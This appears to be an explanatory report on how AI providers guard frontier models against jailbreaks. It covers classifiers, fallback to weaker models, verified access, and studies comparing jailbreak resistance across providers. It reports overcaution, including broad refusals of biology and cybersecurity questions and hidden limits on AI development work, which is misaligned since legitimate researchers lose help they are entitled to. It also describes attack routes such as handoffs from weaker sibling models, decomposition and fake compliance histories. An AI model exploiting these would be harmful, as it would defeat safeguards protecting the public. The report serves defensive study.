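When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that an outside partner had tested the model's safeguards with single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, both with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. This test was fairly easy because the techniques were well known and there were no follow-up messages. Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which an automated attacker had 400 turns and could restart or rewind the conversation after a block. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier models, but most of the tasks were simple and unlike real attacks.

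Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. This should help against a handoff, because the weaker model's harmful answer is still in the conversation when Fable takes over. The page warns that switching back to Fable after a block may trigger another one for the same reason.

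For cybersecurity, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| **High-risk dual use** | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
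| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| **Benign** | Debugging, repairing known flaws | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

The low-risk category overlaps heavily with the safety margin. Blocking part of this category gives Anthropic some protection against decomposition, since someone who divides a cyberattack into pieces may need to scan a target's systems. The margin won't block pieces that are ordinary programming.

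Anthropic keeps all traffic with Fable and Mythos for 30 days to find misuse spread over many requests. This includes traffic from business customers and traffic that goes through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic says it logs every time a person looks at this data and doesn't train models on it. But the rule covers only models about as capable as Mythos or more capable. It doesn't cover Claude Haiku, which someone could use to search for jailbreaks or to combine Fable's answers. Those messages to Haiku may be the most revealing part of the attack, though Anthropic may keep some of them for other reasons.

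Anthropic also charges for requests that a classifier blocks before Fable answers if they fall under biology, distillation (copying a model) or advanced AI development. Anthropic says this disrupts coordinated attacks. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a blocked request of 1,000 tokens would cost one cent, so 10,000 failures would cost $100. That would hardly deter a well-funded group, and honest users also pay when the classifier blocks them by mistake. Anthropic chose these three categories because they have the lowest rates of false alarms, and it doesn't charge for such early blocks in cybersecurity.

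### Why the fallback model must lack the dangerous ability

Fallback only determines what the user gets after a classifier has blocked a request, and does not detect anything itself. Anthropic prefers it to a refusal because Opus can still help the many users whose requests are legitimate.

Sending blocked requests to a fallback model is safe only if that model can't give the dangerous help the classifier is meant to prevent. In the crossword example, sending readers to the small model protects the solution only while that model gets half the clues wrong. If next year's small model can solve the whole grid, readers will get the solution from it even though the classifier still blocks requests to the large model.

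Axios reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it would receive. That may hold only for the hardest requests, since Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 identified all the flaws in Amazon's report. A provider therefore has to compare the two models on the tasks it wants to block, and repeat the comparison whenever it changes the fallback model.

A provider also has to check each subject separately. By autumn 2026, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 sent blocked biology requests to Opus 5, but blocked cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 had turned known Firefox flaws into full working exploits in about half of Anthropic's attempts, so it would be a poor fallback for exploit requests. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Opus 5 itself passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 but answers biology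 questions, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field.

The same article describes how Opus 5's safeguards save computing time. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, checks every request. A second model, which Anthropic trained to judge requests and answers, looks more closely only when the probe flags something. The probe can be oversensitive because the second model can clear requests flagged by mistake.

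Falling back to Opus 4.8 gives an attacker little that they couldn't get by choosing it from the menu. Which models a provider keeps available matters more. Providers can retire weakly guarded models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Anthropic did with some older Opus models in its app. But a provider that relies on an old model for fallback has to keep it running, even if it is easy to jailbreak.

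### What false alarms cost

Most requests are harmless, so even an accurate classifier blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A wider safety margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

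At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic says the model performed as well as Mythos 5 in the other sessions. Almost all of the disruption fell on people working in a few subjects. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Vals AI's scores also show how an average can hide this. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index with fallback on, and 74.92% when every refusal was counted as a failure. But on a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered its score from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th.

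Biology was the extreme case because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer sure this was enough. Anthropic had not trained Mythos-class models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, but in one test they did this better than specialised protein models. The skill is useful for gene therapy, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

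Anthropic could have held the whole model back until it had a more precise classifier, which it says would have taken weeks or months. Instead, it released the model with a crude classifier, which gave most users earlier access but disadvantaged biologists and medical workers.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier. It consulted experts inside and outside the company and rewrote the "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from blocked content. It then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology blocks by 85%. Professional researchers still met many of the remaining blocks, because fields such as molecular design stayed blocked.

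The 85% figure measures convenience. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish how often the old and new versions missed such content, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

Fallback also made it difficult for evaluators to tell which model they had tested. In Artificial Analysis's index, Opus 4.8 took over about 8% of the tasks, and its answers were included in Fable 5's score. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and Opus 4.8 sometimes took over partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on those in which Opus 4.8 took part. These rates aren't a clean comparison of the two models, because the classifiers determined which tasks Opus 4.8 got.

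Fallback is off by default in the API, so evaluators who leave it off know that every answer came from Fable, but they have to decide how to count refusals. Users of Anthropic's apps can also turn off automatic switching, and the help page now says that each answer after a switch is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it.

### A restriction that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 also had hidden limits on some AI development work. Users could not tell when these limits affected an answer, and several prominent researchers objected. Fortune (2026) quotes one critic who joked about the model becoming "a bit dumb" on AI and argued that concentrating such abilities slows scientific progress. Others, such as Ethan Mollick of Wharton, focused on how well the model performed.

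Hiding a restriction may improve security. A visible block shows an attacker that an attempt has failed, which helps them work out what the classifier blocks. If the restriction is hidden, they may waste time on a poor answer. But an honest developer may also waste time on it, because they can't tell a deliberate limit from an ordinary mistake and have no reason to try another model. Hidden restrictions would also cause evaluators more trouble than fallback does, since no log would show which answers to leave out.

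Anthropic has since moved this work into the visible system. Its help page lists a narrow set of AI development tasks that fall back to Opus, including work on AI chip design and systems for training models across many machines. Developers still can't use Fable for these tasks, but they can see that they need another tool.

### Exceptions for verified users

A security tester working for a hospital and a criminal attacking it may send identical requests. No classifier can tell the two apart from the text alone, so providers use verified access, which loosens safeguards for people whose identity and purpose they have checked.

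Anthropic loosens safeguards for approved users by subject. Its Cyber Verification Program lets defenders apply for looser cybersecurity safeguards on Opus. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models that block fewer biology requests. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic planned to let some biologists use the model without its biology safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. A biologist doesn't need help writing exploits, so keeping the cybersecurity safeguards on limits what a dishonest user or someone with a stolen account could obtain.

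Some risk remains, because every exception adds a version of a model that is just as capable but less guarded. Someone who takes over a verified account doesn't need a jailbreak for the subjects the exception covers. The safety of verified access therefore depends on ordinary account security and on monitoring approved users, which is one reason to retain traffic from Mythos as well as Fable.

### How OpenAI's and Google's defences differ

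OpenAI also uses layers of safeguards, but varies them more openly by user. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated as having a critical level of cybersecurity ability. These include refusal training, classifiers around the model and later analysis of misuse. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, the model refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and monitoring covers more context.

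Looking across conversations should help against decomposition, but only if OpenAI recognises a risky account before the attacker has collected the pieces. This is harder when the account is new.

OpenAI has also published a comparison of two of its closed models on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so Astra's failure rate was about a fifth of Sol's. ChatGPT has continued to offer Sol alongside newer models, so a user could search for jailbreaks on Sol and then try them on a newer one.

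OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on Astra to check that it resisted them. The company also ran new automated attacks. Replaying old jailbreaks is a low-effort way to prevent transfer between model generations, but it covers only jailbreaks the provider has already found.

Unlike OpenAI's cybersecurity guidance for developers, the two Astra documents don't mention sending blocked requests to a weaker model. They warn that extra checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more of these disruptions at launch than it ultimately wants. It gave advanced cybersecurity access first to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to other defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

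Google released Gemini 4 Argon in stages, starting with selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, says that abilities at this level require "a phased approach" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*). Google also gave the US government early access.

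About two weeks later, according to the software vendor Future AGI, Google made Argon generally available to developers, with real-time screening for cyber and biological misuse that takes earlier parts of the conversation into account. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers much the same layers of defense as its competitors use: training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch, action against accounts and trusted access. AI News reports that Google DeepMind also searches its logs for subtler misuse that automatic filters might miss, and doesn't present the problem as solved.

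Google's staged release made ordinary users wait for the whole model, whatever they wanted it for. Anthropic's fallback let most users have Fable 5 immediately, but people working in the blocked subjects got Opus instead, with no date for when that would change.

### Comparing providers from outside

Providers mostly compare a new model with their own previous one, which doesn't show whose safeguards are stronger. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on leading models from four companies. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,000 random attacks and 500 that an expert designed. The table shows how many of these were universal by FAR.AI's 75% standard:

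| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The team also found no universal jailbreaks for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so an older model from the same provider is not always an easy target, at least for this kind of attack. Results for the two Grok models were more mixed. Expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other areas. Timm and colleagues did not test small, cheap models from the same providers, which might have weaker safeguards.

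Franco's tests did produce harmful answers from Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but Franco's most successful method adapted to the target's replies, while FAR.AI used fixed attacks. The two studies also counted successes differently, so an attack that works only occasionally is included in Franco's totals but not in FAR.AI's. FAR.AI's automatic judges missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so its counts for the weaker models are probably too low.

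Some of the 67 techniques added fake earlier messages in which the model had complied. The tests therefore covered part of the weakness that handoffs exploit, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood them. But a fake example of compliance is easier to dismiss than a sibling model's detailed answer to the request the user wants to continue.

Some companies seem to have stronger safeguards because they have put more effort into them. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies argues that safeguards have improved through targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, not because models became more capable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the strongest results to more than a year of such work, and notes that other companies already use defences against every type of attack that succeeded. By the same reasoning, a provider could protect its cheaper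 models better if it accepted the extra costs.

### Using a small model as an early warning

A provider can also use a tiny, poorly guarded model to protect a large one. If jailbreaks that work on the large model tend to work on the tiny one too, the provider can give each prompt to the tiny model first and check the response. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* tests this idea.

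The small model writes 20 draft answers, which the user never sees. A safety classifier reads the prompt together with each draft, and if it marks at least four of the 20 as unsafe, the system refuses the request before the large model runs. Checking drafts helps because an answer often reveals what the user wanted, even when the request is disguised and may look innocent. Harmless prompts almost never produced unsafe drafts, so the threshold can be low enough that the system can detect a jailbreak that works on only some of the drafts.

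The researchers protected three open models, including Llama 3 70B, with draft models of 125 and 135 million parameters. With the smaller draft model, the system missed 32.4% fewer attacks on average than the same classifier reading only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for an attack that adds nonsense text and less than 8% for one that writes more natural prompts. The smaller reduction is more relevant to jailbreaks that use a sibling model, because natural-sounding jailbreaks transferred better in Angell and colleagues' study.

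The system took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to detect an attack. Checking the large model's answer only after it was finished took much longer, in one case more than 334 seconds. The system allowed 98% of harmless prompts, as did the classifier alone. But those prompts were general writing and reasoning tasks, so the result doesn't show how the system would treat a nurse's question about toxins or a programmer's question about a security flaw.

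A provider could use its own smallest model to write the drafts, but neither draft model in the main tests came from the same family as the model it protected. The method would probably miss requests written in a cipher that the small model can't decode. It would also do little against decomposition, because each piece of the request looks harmless and would produce a harmless draft. An attacker who knew about the system might look for prompts that affect only the large model. The researchers think this would be difficult because the two models divide text into tokens differently, but models from the same family may not.

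### Does a defence for one sibling suit another?

A provider with many models can save money by tuning a defence on one and reusing it on the others. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether having the same provider is a good basis for choosing which models should share a defence. The study covered 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from small open models to closed ones such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

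The defence placed a single example of a harmful request and a refusal in front of every prompt. For each of 23 models, the study tried 220 examples, kept the one that best reduced successful attacks, and then tested it on other models.

To measure how similarly two models behave, Helm and colleagues gave both the same prompts. They used another AI model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated:

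distance = √(average squared difference between the two models' answers, across all prompts)

A small distance means the models tend to give similar answers. Unlike Angell and colleagues' measure of similarity, this distance can be calculated without access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can also use it on closed models in the same family.

For 30 models, the researchers could compare a defence from the same provider with one from the model that behaved most similarly. The table shows how far each lowered the attack success rate:

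| Source of the defence | Judge that looks for refusal phrases | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Most similar behaviour** | 32.7 points | 22.1 points |
| **Same provider** | 28.6 points | 21.2 points |

Under the first judge's scoring, the defence from the behaviourally similar model was better in 14 cases, worse in 8 and tied in 8. The typical margin was 8.7 points when it was better and 0.8 when it was worse. Under the AI judge's scoring, its average advantage was less than one point, so matching models by behaviour may help only slightly.

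When scored by the first judge, a defence from the same provider did no better than one from a model chosen at random, so a defence that protects one of a company's models may not protect the next. The company may still not need to develop a defence from scratch for each model. In a smaller comparison of 15 models, defences from three representative models gave at least 93% of the benefit of choosing from all 23.

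A shared provider was also a poor guide to how vulnerable a model was. Helm and colleagues could predict a new model's attack success rate more accurately from its answers to only five test prompts than from the average rate of the provider's other models. Their method combined the new model's results on those prompts with the known rates of models that behaved similarly. A provider could use such a test to decide which of its models to examine first.

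The defence also made the 23 models refuse many more harmless requests. When they used the examples that worked best for them, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 73% to 41% according to the first judge and from 68% to 47% according to the AI judge. On attacks that the researchers had not used for tuning, harmful answers fell by about as much as harmless ones, so the examples had mostly taught the models to refuse more requests of every kind. Helm and colleagues tested no other kind of defence, so a classifier might transfer between sibling models better or worse than these examples did.
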